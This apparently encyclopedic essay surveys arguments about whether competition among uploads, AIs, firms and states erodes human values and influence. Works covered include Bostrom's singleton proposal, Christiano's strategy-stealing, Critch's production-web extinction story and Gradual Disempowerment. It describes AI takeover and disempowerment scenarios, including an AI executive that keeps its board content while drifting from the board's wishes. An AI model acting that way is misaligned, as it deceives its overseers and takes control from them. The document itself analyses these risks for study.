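The two types grow at the same rate when the tax on A's return is τ = 0.1 × b, where b is B's share of all resources. If each type holds half, a 5% tax is enough to make both grow by 9.5% and stop B's share from falling. If B still holds 99%, the tax has to be 9.9%, because a few A's must subsidize many B's. These rates are modest compared with today's income taxes, though they would rise if B spent more of its return.

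Bostrom's policy only needs to restrain the non-eudaemonic agents that would reduce the total room available to eudaemonic ones. He doesn't want to get rid of all non-eudaemonic agents, since many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans.

### Why a free market might not be enough

Bostrom has three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could manage without a subsidy or other policy, even if they invested part of their money in growth and spent the rest on things they enjoy, such as art and leisure.

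Growth-maximisers might steal property in a coup or in many small raids, or they might quietly persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain. Even perfect property rights don't cover what nobody owns yet, so most of the universe would still go to whoever arrives first, as in Hanson's colonisation race.

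The values of eudaemonic agents might also drift. Suppose A and B grow equally fast, but in each period 0.1% of B's wealth passes to heirs or altered copies with A's values, and none passes the other way. B's share would halve in about 693 periods. Bostrom suggests some ways to slow drift. Uploads don't age, their copies can be exact, and they could make "safety pacts", which give trusted agents the power to undo any change to an upload's mind that the upload would have rejected beforehand. Drift may therefore be the easiest of the three problems to solve.

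The remaining problem is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $100 to make sure that eudaemonic agents exist in the far future, and that a $50 million fund would achieve it. If everyone gives $50, everyone is better off. But one person's $50 is a millionth of the fund, and a person who keeps it gets the same future as everyone else. If they all reason this way, the fund stays empty. This standard economic argument is sound for people who care about what the universe will contain long after their time. It doesn't apply to agents who want a good life for themselves, because each one benefits directly from the money it spends on that.

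### Why a local power can't do it alone

Suppose one country adopts the tax and subsidy, and each type holds half of its wealth. The country grows by 9.5% per period. A neighbouring country made up entirely of A's grows by 10%, so it doubles in size relative to the first about every 152 periods. The policy has ended selection between agents inside the country, but selection now occurs between countries.

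Bostrom concludes that any local power that favours eudaemonic activities at the expense of growth will eventually become marginal, disappear or give up the policy. This could happen soon if uploads can reproduce very quickly. A government that expects to lose may even cut back on eudaemonic activities before any rival has overtaken it. The only exception would be a policy that also maximised productivity, in which case eudaemonic agents wouldn't need help.

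A singleton has no outside competitors, so selection can't come back at a higher level. In a later note that defines the term, Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives it the power to block any threat to its own supremacy and to control important matters such as taxation and territory. By this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. But a singleton could take many forms:

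- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- a superintelligent machine that nobody can defy, which might enforce a few basic rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- a set of values that all sufficiently advanced cultures come to share
- a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment, so that once enough people follow it, the rest join out of self-interest

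With a definition this broad, the claim that only a singleton could control evolution is less drastic than it sounds. It means that the rules must cover everybody who might compete, and that they must last. A treaty could be enough if nobody were able to leave it or cheat. (Later writers have looked for weaker forms of coordination that might work, and a later section covers them.)

Space colonisation makes this harder because a colony many light years away can ignore its home government. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and build the same desire into their descendants. It could also delay colonisation until it could do this reliably. This would be technically demanding, and it comes close to preventing unwanted types from arising, which he had rejected as a strategy on its own.

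The remedy also has serious dangers. If a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or give its people an example to follow. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no other states to do this, and that it might use surveillance and mind control to last forever. Ending the competition that erodes values would therefore also remove a way of correcting bad governments. He still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations.

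### An alliance that nobody can leave

Bostrom thinks there is one way eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it, which depends on advanced agents being able to negotiate. Plants and animals can't, and ecologists expect the less efficient of two species competing for the same niche to die out. If advanced agents fought a war over resources, eudaemonic agents would not all be on one side, and coalitions that mixed them with other agents would compete for allies. Mind-scanning and control over motivation might allow an agent to prove that it would never desert. Coalitions would then have reason to offer uncommitted agents good terms while the outcome was still in doubt. Some eudaemonic agents would have joined the winning side, and they would be permanently safe because its members could no longer change their allegiance.

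This shows that less efficient agents can survive if they can make binding deals before they become too weak to be worth recruiting, though the deals would help them little if they joined the losing side. Bostrom calls this route a detour because the war would waste resources and might kill everyone, and because the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. He thinks it would be better to create a singleton directly.

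Bostrom's essay says we have no strong reason to believe either that the dystopian scenarios are the default course of evolution or that they aren't. The argument for a singleton applies only if they are the default. Even then, Bostrom treats what anyone should do now as a separate question, since creating a singleton could raise the risk of permanent global oppression. But *Existential Risks* gives a reason not to put the question off for too long. The erosion of values might take ages, but it could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had started.

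### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with what happens if no single AI takes over, and it repeats much of the 2004 argument. Its most quoted line is a new description of the society without consciousness, "A Disneyland with no children." The chapter also adds more about how people and digital workers would live. Most humans might be very poor and live off small savings or state support, surrounded by technologies they can't afford. The reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 18* also lists the worries that employers might select digital minds that enjoy something close to slavery, and might routinely create copies for a short job and then switch them off. The book is less gloomy about non-stop work than the essay, which pictured it as drudgery. It leaves open whether such work would be miserable, partly because happy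 workers might work harder. The last part of the chapter covers a new question, whether a multipolar world would later turn into a singleton on its own.

That line prompted a response from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander goes further than Bostrom and says that harsh competition between agents who can edit minds "necessarily" strips away love, family, art and hobbies. Alexander argues that an agent that gave up some profit for the sake of a principle would soon go extinct. The post offers little defence of this claim, which assumes that no such principle ever helps an agent compete. In a part of the post labelled "total crackpottery", Alexander offers a faint hope. The activity of trillions of tiny economic agents might contain patterns that copy themselves, as some patterns do in Conway's Game of Life,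 a simple simulation of cells on a grid. Such patterns could evolve and perhaps become intelligent, while being no more aware of the economy beneath them than we are of individual atoms in daily life.

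## Whether agents with good values must lose, 2010 to 2025

Premise 3 of the objection says that agents who drop resource-consuming values grow faster than agents who keep spending resources on them. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who both write about the long-term effects of AI, think an agent can often keep its values without falling behind. If it cares about the distant future, it can reinvest everything now, as a growth-maximiser does, and later spend its resources on what it values. Shulman had earlier examined another way to protect values, in which copies of one mind prevent selection among themselves.

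### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what related uploads could do if they were willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. It could save the state of a worker at its most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterwards. None of its workers would be tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs shorter than about an hour. The group could also try new training methods or software changes on thousands of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others.

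Few people would volunteer to join a superorganism if they thought of each deletion as a death. But in a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the original body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. A superorganism also wouldn't need many recruits, since one willing upload could be copied to supply all its workers.

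Deletion also stops selection inside the group. Suppose one copy of Ann, the uploaded lawyer in the earlier example, grows fond of her own life and starts to copy herself in secret. In Hanson's market, her lineage might spread. In a superorganism, the group replaces her that evening with a fresh copy of the saved Ann, who has never had such thoughts. The copies still differ by evening, but they pass none of their differences on, so Lewontin's condition of heredity fails. Hanson's competing lineages also flood the market, while members who want the same thing can agree not to. A superorganism with a rare skill could limit its numbers and spend the profit on whatever it valued.

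Selection between groups remains, however. Near subsistence, even a modest advantage in productivity lets a group outbid its rivals for hardware, so Shulman expects superorganisms to take over any unregulated market. Like a minimum wage, a ban on superorganisms in one country would let countries without it pull ahead. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but whose retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary uploads would face a 90% chance of death if they attacked, while a superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace on hardware built with the spoils.

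Competition between superorganisms could also damage the values that each one protects internally. If a software change raises output but carries some risk of madness or altered aims, a group that refuses it may fall below subsistence when others accept it. Like Bostrom, Shulman thinks only a singleton could remove this pressure, but he argues that superorganisms would make one easier to create. Two states that distrust each other could set up joint teams of inspectors, copied from both sides. If the inspectors could send only short public messages and were regularly reset to an earlier saved version, neither side would have to fear spying. Shulman presented the argument for AIs as well as uploads in a January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

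Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a small team shares them more closely than a nation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved copy would therefore innovate slowly. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would give uploads most of the same benefits, because an upload can agree in advance that a copy will stop running when it can no longer cover its costs. He accepts that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect one that spans the world.

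If Hanson is right about the size of superorganisms, there would be many of them, which leaves more room for selection between them. So they could preserve good values for a long time only if the superorganisms with those values also competed well against outsiders.

### Growing first and spending later

In the opening example, type B grows by 9% per period because of its spending, while type A grows by 10%, so B's share falls from 99% to half in 503 periods. If B postpones its spending, it also grows by 10%, and its share stays at 99% for as long as it waits.

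By period 503, a B that has waited owns 99 times as much as a B that has spent a little all along. The spending B has gained very little in exchange, because its total consumption by then is only about a ninth of what it still owns.

But B has to stop waiting at some point if it is ever to enjoy anything. If it starts to spend at period 503 while A goes on reinvesting, its share falls just as before, only 503 periods later:

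| Periods elapsed | B's share if it spends from the start | B's share if it waits 503 periods | B's share if it is still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 503 | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,006 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,509 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

Patience therefore works only if there comes a time when nobody can grow any further at B's expense and B can defend its property with less than that property yields. In a Malthusian world, where agents need every resource just to keep what they have, a patient B would never get to spend anything.

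Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, argues that the race for space does end. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations setting out to colonise an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send self-replicating probes, which must carry so much software, star charts and technical knowledge that an instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might increase the stored data by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years. Luck, such as a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

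If unclaimed stars went on forever, even this tiny lag would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. But the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach of any probe. Probes can reach only those within some billions of light years, so selection can act only over a limited distance. Error-correcting codes would keep the instruction intact during the journey.

Shulman also answers Hanson's colonisation race, in which the leaders burn almost everything for speed. The Eudaimonians would burn resources too at first, whenever they gained more than they lost by it. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to gain, and they would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they reached.

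One reader commented that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control, and the reply was that it's easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. Another reader raised a more serious difficulty, that the Eudaimonians might need all their resources to defend the stars they settled. Shulman (or whoever answered for him) replied that interstellar distances are large, and that a civilisation under threat could at least quickly use its resources on things it values instead of saving them for trillions of years.

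### Which values can wait

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, takes this reasoning further and argues that natural selection favours patience, not selfishness. Whether an agent wants to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of itself, it has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and stop others from taking everything. Both kinds of agent therefore behave the same way, and selection favours neither. It does disfavour agents that want their rewards soon, because they invest less.

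History doesn't look like this, and Christiano suggests two reasons. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution could get them to multiply only by giving them immediate desires that lead them to do so. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values. Organisations have a similar problem, since a charity meant to last for generations has to keep hiring people with values of their own. AIs that planned well and copied their goals exactly would have neither limitation.

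This is a good reply to the claim that altruists must lose, but it doesn't show that all human values would survive. Christiano expects preferences about one's own near future to die out. Nobody can wait 500 periods to take an afternoon off that they want this week, or to be kind to a neighbour who is in pain now. A world controlled by patient agents might contain hardly any leisure or kindness until the race was over, and then a great deal. Christiano is optimistic about that later stage because he thinks people's long-term wishes are mostly decent, and he would expect altruists to create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

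### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, names the patience reply and states it more carefully. In game theory, a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano's assumption is that whatever an AI with bad values could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

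The assumption supports an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. If a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, the humans can be treated as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep about 99% of the total. A majority can generally copy a minority in this way, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, an agent that prefers to work with others who share its values does better when such partners are common.

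Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that nobody may know how to make a powerful AI pursue human aims. If every capable AI wants paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. He also worries about bargaining, where a 1% minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The 99% can't make the same threat if they want the world to survive.

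Another failure is that people care about the present. If humans devote only a tenth of their resources to the long-term future and the AI devotes everything, the AI's share of long-term influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano considers this a one-time loss. His humans never touch the tenth they set aside, whereas B in the opening example spends a little of every return, so its share keeps falling. If B instead consumed nine tenths of its wealth at the start and reinvested the whole return on the rest, its share would drop to about 91% and stay there. Even a small fixed fund for the future is therefore much safer than spending a little of every return.

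Wei Dai, who had earlier debated the colonisation race with Hanson, was less comfortable with a one-time loss. People might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the future, and by then much of its potential value could be gone. He also doubted that people could copy strategies they don't understand, and argued that an AI that has to respect its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that owners don't need to know how the AI acquires influence, because they can ask it to do so and to leave them in control of that influence. He agreed that people might hand resources to a badly chosen AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

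Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can often stop the minority instead.

### Successors that keep the same values

A patient agent must still want the same things when the time comes to spend. It will probably have redesigned itself many times by then, or handed its property to successors far more capable than itself. Whether it can pass its values on at low cost largely decides which of these futures follows:

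- One AI improves itself so quickly that no other can catch up. It fixes its goals and shapes the future according to them.
- Many AIs share power, and each builds successors with exactly its own values. The mixture of values at the start then lasts, and competition no longer changes it.
- Many AIs share power, but none can be sure what its successors will want. Values keep changing, partly by accident and partly because some do better than others.

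The patience reply works in the second case. In the third, an agent that is content for any of its descendants to hold power has an advantage over one that insists on particular values, because it can adopt a promising new design at once, while the other must first check that the design keeps those values.

Suppose A reinvests its whole return, while B spends 1% of its return on checking its successors and reinvests the rest. As in the opening example, A then needs about 5,050 periods to grow from 1% of all resources to half. If B skips the checks and its values drift at the rate assumed earlier, 0.1% of its wealth per period, its share halves in about 693 periods. Checking is therefore worthwhile for B, and would be even if it used up to about 7% of the return. But checking only slows B's decline unless the share of the return it uses eventually falls to almost nothing.

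Optimists expect selection to act on AIs' values for a few generations at most before those values become stable. An AI that is taking stars apart for energy would have the resources to check a successor's design ten times, and a lot to lose from a mistake. Once it had worked out a theory of how to check designs, it might not need another.

The opposing view is that ensuring a successor shares one's goals gets harder as the minds get more capable. A superintelligence could probably make sure of a human-level AI's goals in minutes, but its successor would be another superintelligence with an unfamiliar design. Today's neural networks have no separate component containing their goals that an engineer could copy into a successor. A network with the goal of making paperclips might understand its own weights no better than its developers do. Human history offers some support for the idea that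 loose control can be beneficial, since colonies have often broken with the countries that founded them, yet some of those countries gained lasting influence through colonies they couldn't control. This is weak evidence about AI, though, because no empire could inspect or copy its colonists' minds.

The pressure probably also depends on how much is left to claim. When new territory or new technology offers large gains, agents that rush ahead without checking do well. Once the gains run out, recklessness brings less benefit, and agents with stable values should do better. This fits Shulman's picture of a race that ends, but it means that values are in the most danger at the beginning, before patient agents have secured anything.

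One defender of the third scenario gives it at least a 30% chance and points out that it threatens bad values as well as good ones. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would also struggle to keep that goal through a long series of redesigns. The same writer guesses the resulting future would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

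Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, revisited the whole problem in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He begins by distinguishing labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith is sure that human labour can't compete with advanced AI in the long run. Human values might still compete if AIs did the work and gave the proceeds to people to use as they liked.

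This would require AIs that reliably pursue the aims people give them. Making them reliable may take extra resources, and developers who skip that work could get ahead. Carlsmith sets this problem aside and asks whether some values would be a handicap even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

He then distinguishes two problems that he thinks earlier writers often confused. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Suppose two civilisations are racing for 100 galaxies, and each burns 15 to keep up with the other. They end up with 35 usable galaxies each, but could have had 50 by agreeing to go slowly. Both sides want such an agreement, even if one only wants the galaxies for paperclips. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help agents make promises they can't break.

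The other problem is a failure of strategy stealing. His main example is a locust-like rival, which values growth and consumption for their own sake. (The locust comparison comes from earlier writing, and he said he might prefer "power maximizer".) A locust doesn't regard the 30 burnt galaxies as a waste, so an agreement to save them offers it nothing. This may be slightly too pessimistic. A locust that wanted to consume as much as possible, and didn't care about speed, might accept extra galaxies in return for not fighting, though it would still burn whatever it got.

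Patient agents can copy much of what a locust does, including burning one galaxy to win two more, but they won't burn one galaxy to win half of another. A locust's advantage therefore comes only from burning more than it wins. Carlsmith says nobody knows how large that advantage is. Shulman's examples suggest it could be small, at least in the late stages of a race. He imagines locusts dismantling whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that makes the leading probes a trillionth faster for a short time. The advantage would be larger if attack were easier than defence, because good agents would have to match the locusts' weapons and the locusts would have no wish to limit an arms race.

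Agents can also become locusts gradually. Those that want money or power as a means to something else may come to want it for its own sake, and will then keep accumulating it without ever spending it. Carlsmith thinks competition pushes in this direction at every step. If so, locusts are a greater danger than their strangeness suggests. This danger is related to the problem of successors, because an agent with perfectly stable values couldn't come to want growth for its own sake.

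### Other handicaps

Carlsmith lists several more reasons good agents might be unable to copy their rivals. The most obvious is that they may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. Christiano noted the same problem and thought that strong scruples would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous. As Hall argued, honesty is often an advantage, which reduces this handicap, but only in dealings where others can find out who is honest.

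The most competitive way to grow may also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. If the cheapest workers were digital minds that suffered, a good agent would have to use fewer of them or cause the harm it wanted to prevent. Patience wouldn't help, because the suffering would happen during the race. Carlsmith adds that the success of liberal societies over the past century is only weak evidence that decent political systems win, because people have tried few of the possible systems.

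Good agents may also have to protect frail humans. A rival that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano thinks that in the worst case AIs could put humans into storage and revive them later, though most people would hate this and he considers it very unlikely to be necessary. Protecting people from manipulation could be harder. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing the owner's mind, and few owners would be willing to stop talking to other people. A simple ideology might also win converts that a more complicated and humane one could not.

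Finally, careless agents may move faster. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering saves the time and expense of finding out, even if the answer would horrify it. One reader of Carlsmith's talk worried about a race to launch space probes, which would favour those who left before deciding what they wanted. Christiano was less concerned about recklessness that might destroy the world, because extinction seems much harder to cause by accident than on purpose.

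Several of these handicaps could affect bad agents too, as a member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out. A cruel agent might have strict rules of its own, or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed that his method was slightly unfair, since he could search all possible values for the one rival that has an advantage over good agents. Competition might never produce that rival. There may not even be a single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. These objections weaken the case that good values are at a disadvantage in general. They do less to answer the worry about locusts, because selection would favour agents that value growth for its own sake wherever that helped them grow.

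### How much locusts might take

Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures probably require some restriction on locust-like values, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to impose it. A commenter on the talk thought this overstated the threat, because resources in space are far apart and take a long time to reach, so whoever arrives first can probably defend them with a small part of what they yield. The commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and the expected loss from leaving locusts unchecked at about 20% of the future's value.

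The estimate is useful because it shows how much depends on the physics of conflict in space. But it is very rough, and another participant complained that the 80% had little argument behind it. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. In a worse case, someone might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. An agent with few resources could then do unlimited damage, and local defences would not help.

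The 20% expected loss comes from a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything, not from losing a fifth of the galaxies. It also seems to leave out what Locusts could take peacefully. Shulman pointed out in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* that if Eudaimonians and Locusts split the universe evenly, the result could be only half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all. Locusts that began with a tenth of all resources and expanded at the same speed as everyone else would end up with about a tenth of the universe, even if nobody fought.

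## Competition among firms and states that rely on AI, 2014 to 2026

The arguments so far have mostly concerned uploads, space colonists and AIs that redesign themselves. Since 2014, several writers have applied the same reasoning to companies, governments and other institutions that exist today. They ask how competition between these institutions already harms people, and how much worse the harm might become once AI does the work.

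### A trap that everyone can see

The best-known version is Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god whose worshippers are said to have sacrificed children in return for victory in war. Alexander uses the name for a general pattern in which one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something it values, and the others must do the same or fail. Eventually all of them have lost what they sacrificed, and none is ahead. The earlier example of agents that all give up leisure to compete for computing power follows this pattern.

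In one of Alexander's examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's pollution costs $300 a month. A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 a month and loses only $1.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
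|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Once 300 farmers have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn no more than everyone did at the start. But each remaining farmer would still gain $299 by joining them. A promise to keep filtering doesn't help unless someone enforces it, because each farmer does best by breaking the promise while the others keep it. (Carlsmith complains that the word "Moloch" merges traps like this one, which everybody wants to escape, with contests that some values simply lose.)

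Alexander gives four reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people care about. Resources are unusually plentiful now. Human bodies limit how hard anyone can drive a worker. Governments and other groups can punish those who break agreements. And companies and politicians often compete by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please its customers and offer enough to attract pickers. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to offer them anything.

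Alexander expects technology to weaken all four protections. His remedy is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition, a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Hanson rejects both the fear that competition will erode human values and the proposal to prevent this with a single AI ruler. Competition has shaped animal brains for at least half a billion years, and he thinks those animals had, on average, lives worth living. He can accept modest changes in his descendants' values. He considers a single AI ruler a much bigger gamble, because it might decay, destroy itself or stop people from settling distant places. For ordinary competitive traps, he recommends testing solutions on a small scale, since people are more willing to adopt something that has already worked.

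The two also disagreed about *The Age of Em*. Alexander predicted in a review that employers would drug and edit ems until they thought only about work. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make workers more productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. He added that an em economy would want to copy people like Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also found time to write long essays.

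This reply works well for minds copied from humans, because an employer who removes one part of such a mind may damage others. It is weaker for AIs that never had those parts. Hanson's point about the past is also open to Bostrom's objection that a long trend can reverse, and the coffee robot is a specific reason to think this one might. Still, people do escape some traps. Alexander's list includes science, where no researcher gains by being the first to adopt stricter statistics, yet scientists have improved their statistical standards.

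### Cutting corners on more than safety

Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, brought this pattern into the study of AI policy. People who worry about a race to build AI usually worry about safety, because a developer who is afraid of losing may test less and release sooner. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) extends this concern to any human value that lowers competitive performance, since intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. He calls this value erosion and warns that, in the long run, it could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that make bad values permanent.

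It may be impossible to blame anyone for such a loss. Dafoe compares AI with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, though no one person or company was clearly at fault.

Dafoe suggests that global economic competition could already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. These examples are plausible, but he doesn't try to separate competition from other causes. Competition also doesn't always have this effect. The European Union strengthened its privacy law in 2018 despite competition from countries with looser rules.

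Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that similar pressure spreads a new technology. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group.

### Firms that trade mainly with one another

Alexander and Dafoe are concerned with values, whoever holds them. Two later accounts are mainly about human influence, meaning people's power to decide what happens. People could keep their influence and still lose things they value, for example if they ran every company but abolished weekends to keep up with competitors. They could also lose all their influence to AIs that were kind and playful, and much of what they value would survive.

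The first of these accounts is by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story in which automated companies cause human extinction, though no single person or AI is responsible:

1. Competing technology companies sell AI tools that advise managers and soon do nearly all of the managers' work.
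2. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so companies in almost every industry automate.
3. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops an AI engineer that can improve the management software. Software and robots replace almost all the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
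5. The companies adopt digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm in court.
6. People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

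In another version, AI takes over engineering before management. In a third, the banks automate too, and countries with loose rules attract the new companies and grow quickly, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up.

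Correcting or shutting down one company may therefore achieve very little. Critch wants developers to give AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he also wants institutions that reduce the pressure to compete.

### Would the owners notice?

Christiano asked why the shareholders in this story end up with nothing, if their companies' AIs are supposed to serve them. Competition explains why companies would produce and invest as much as possible, but it doesn't explain why the proceeds never reach the owners. Owners who spent a little would not fall behind quickly either. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their returns and one owner reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share has fallen by only about a third. (Christiano's own rough figure was a half.)

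Shulman added that AIs that served governments honestly would warn them about what was coming. A few governments control so much of the world's wealth and military power that they could force a slowdown, and their leaders would have a strong motive to do so because their own lives would be at risk.

Critch answered that an AI can serve people more or less well, and that competition pushes AIs to serve them less well. For example, the board of an automated company might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board wants is a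 standard example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to fix.

Critch's point about meetings is convincing, because the delay they cause could ruin a company in a fast market even if it would do little harm in a slow one. The last steps of the story are harder to believe. Board members who were running out of drinking water would have a strong reason to meet, and an AI that served them even moderately well would have warned them earlier. Critch nevertheless put the chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

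### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of how people could lose influence without any AI trying to seize it. People have some direct control over institutions through voting and shopping. But institutions also treat people well because they depend on them, and AI could end that dependence.

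Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work, less income goes to wages, and a growing share of production may go toward what automated companies and governments buy.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on its citizens' wages and spending. A general strike threatens most of its budget, so it has to listen to the strikers. If 90% of its revenue later comes from automated companies, a strike threatens at most 10%, and the government has more to fear from a company that might move abroad. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which a robot army might not do. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with countries that live off oil, whose governments often depend little on taxpayers and answer less to them.

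Culture also depends on people to create it and pass it on, so a custom that badly harms its followers tends to spread less. AIs that write, recommend and consume much of the world's culture could remove this limit. This part of the argument is closest to value erosion, because it concerns what people come to want as well as their power to get it.

If people lose influence in one area, they could lose it in the others too. Rich automated companies can lobby for weaker laws, and a state that depends on those companies has little reason to resist. Media written by AI can persuade voters that all is well. People now use politics to correct markets and public opinion to correct politicians, but they couldn't do so if they lost influence over all of these at once.

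The comparison with oil states supports the argument only in part. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil, and it has remained one. Rich countries also support many pensioners who no longer do paid work, although pensioners vote, and most of them paid taxes for decades. People can evidently keep their legal rights long after a state stops needing their economic contribution, but nobody has seen what happens when a state needs hardly any of its citizens.

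Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised much the same objection to this paper as Christiano had to Critch. He finds the scenario implausible if developers can make each AI do what they intend at little extra cost. He worries more that a few people might use obedient AIs to seize power, which calls for different remedies. Kulveit responded that companies, states and other institutions, rather than individuals, build and run most AIs, and that these institutions serve people's interests less well than they seem to. He argued that AIs that served them faithfully could help them keep power after people had lost it.

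Kulveit's reply is that people might lose influence even if no AI disobeys. But an institution's AI still takes orders from someone, who for now is human. The reply therefore holds only if the institutions' leaders can't change course even when they want to. The polluted lake shows how that could happen, since no farmer can control the water by controlling a single farm.

### A safety commitment that depends on competitors

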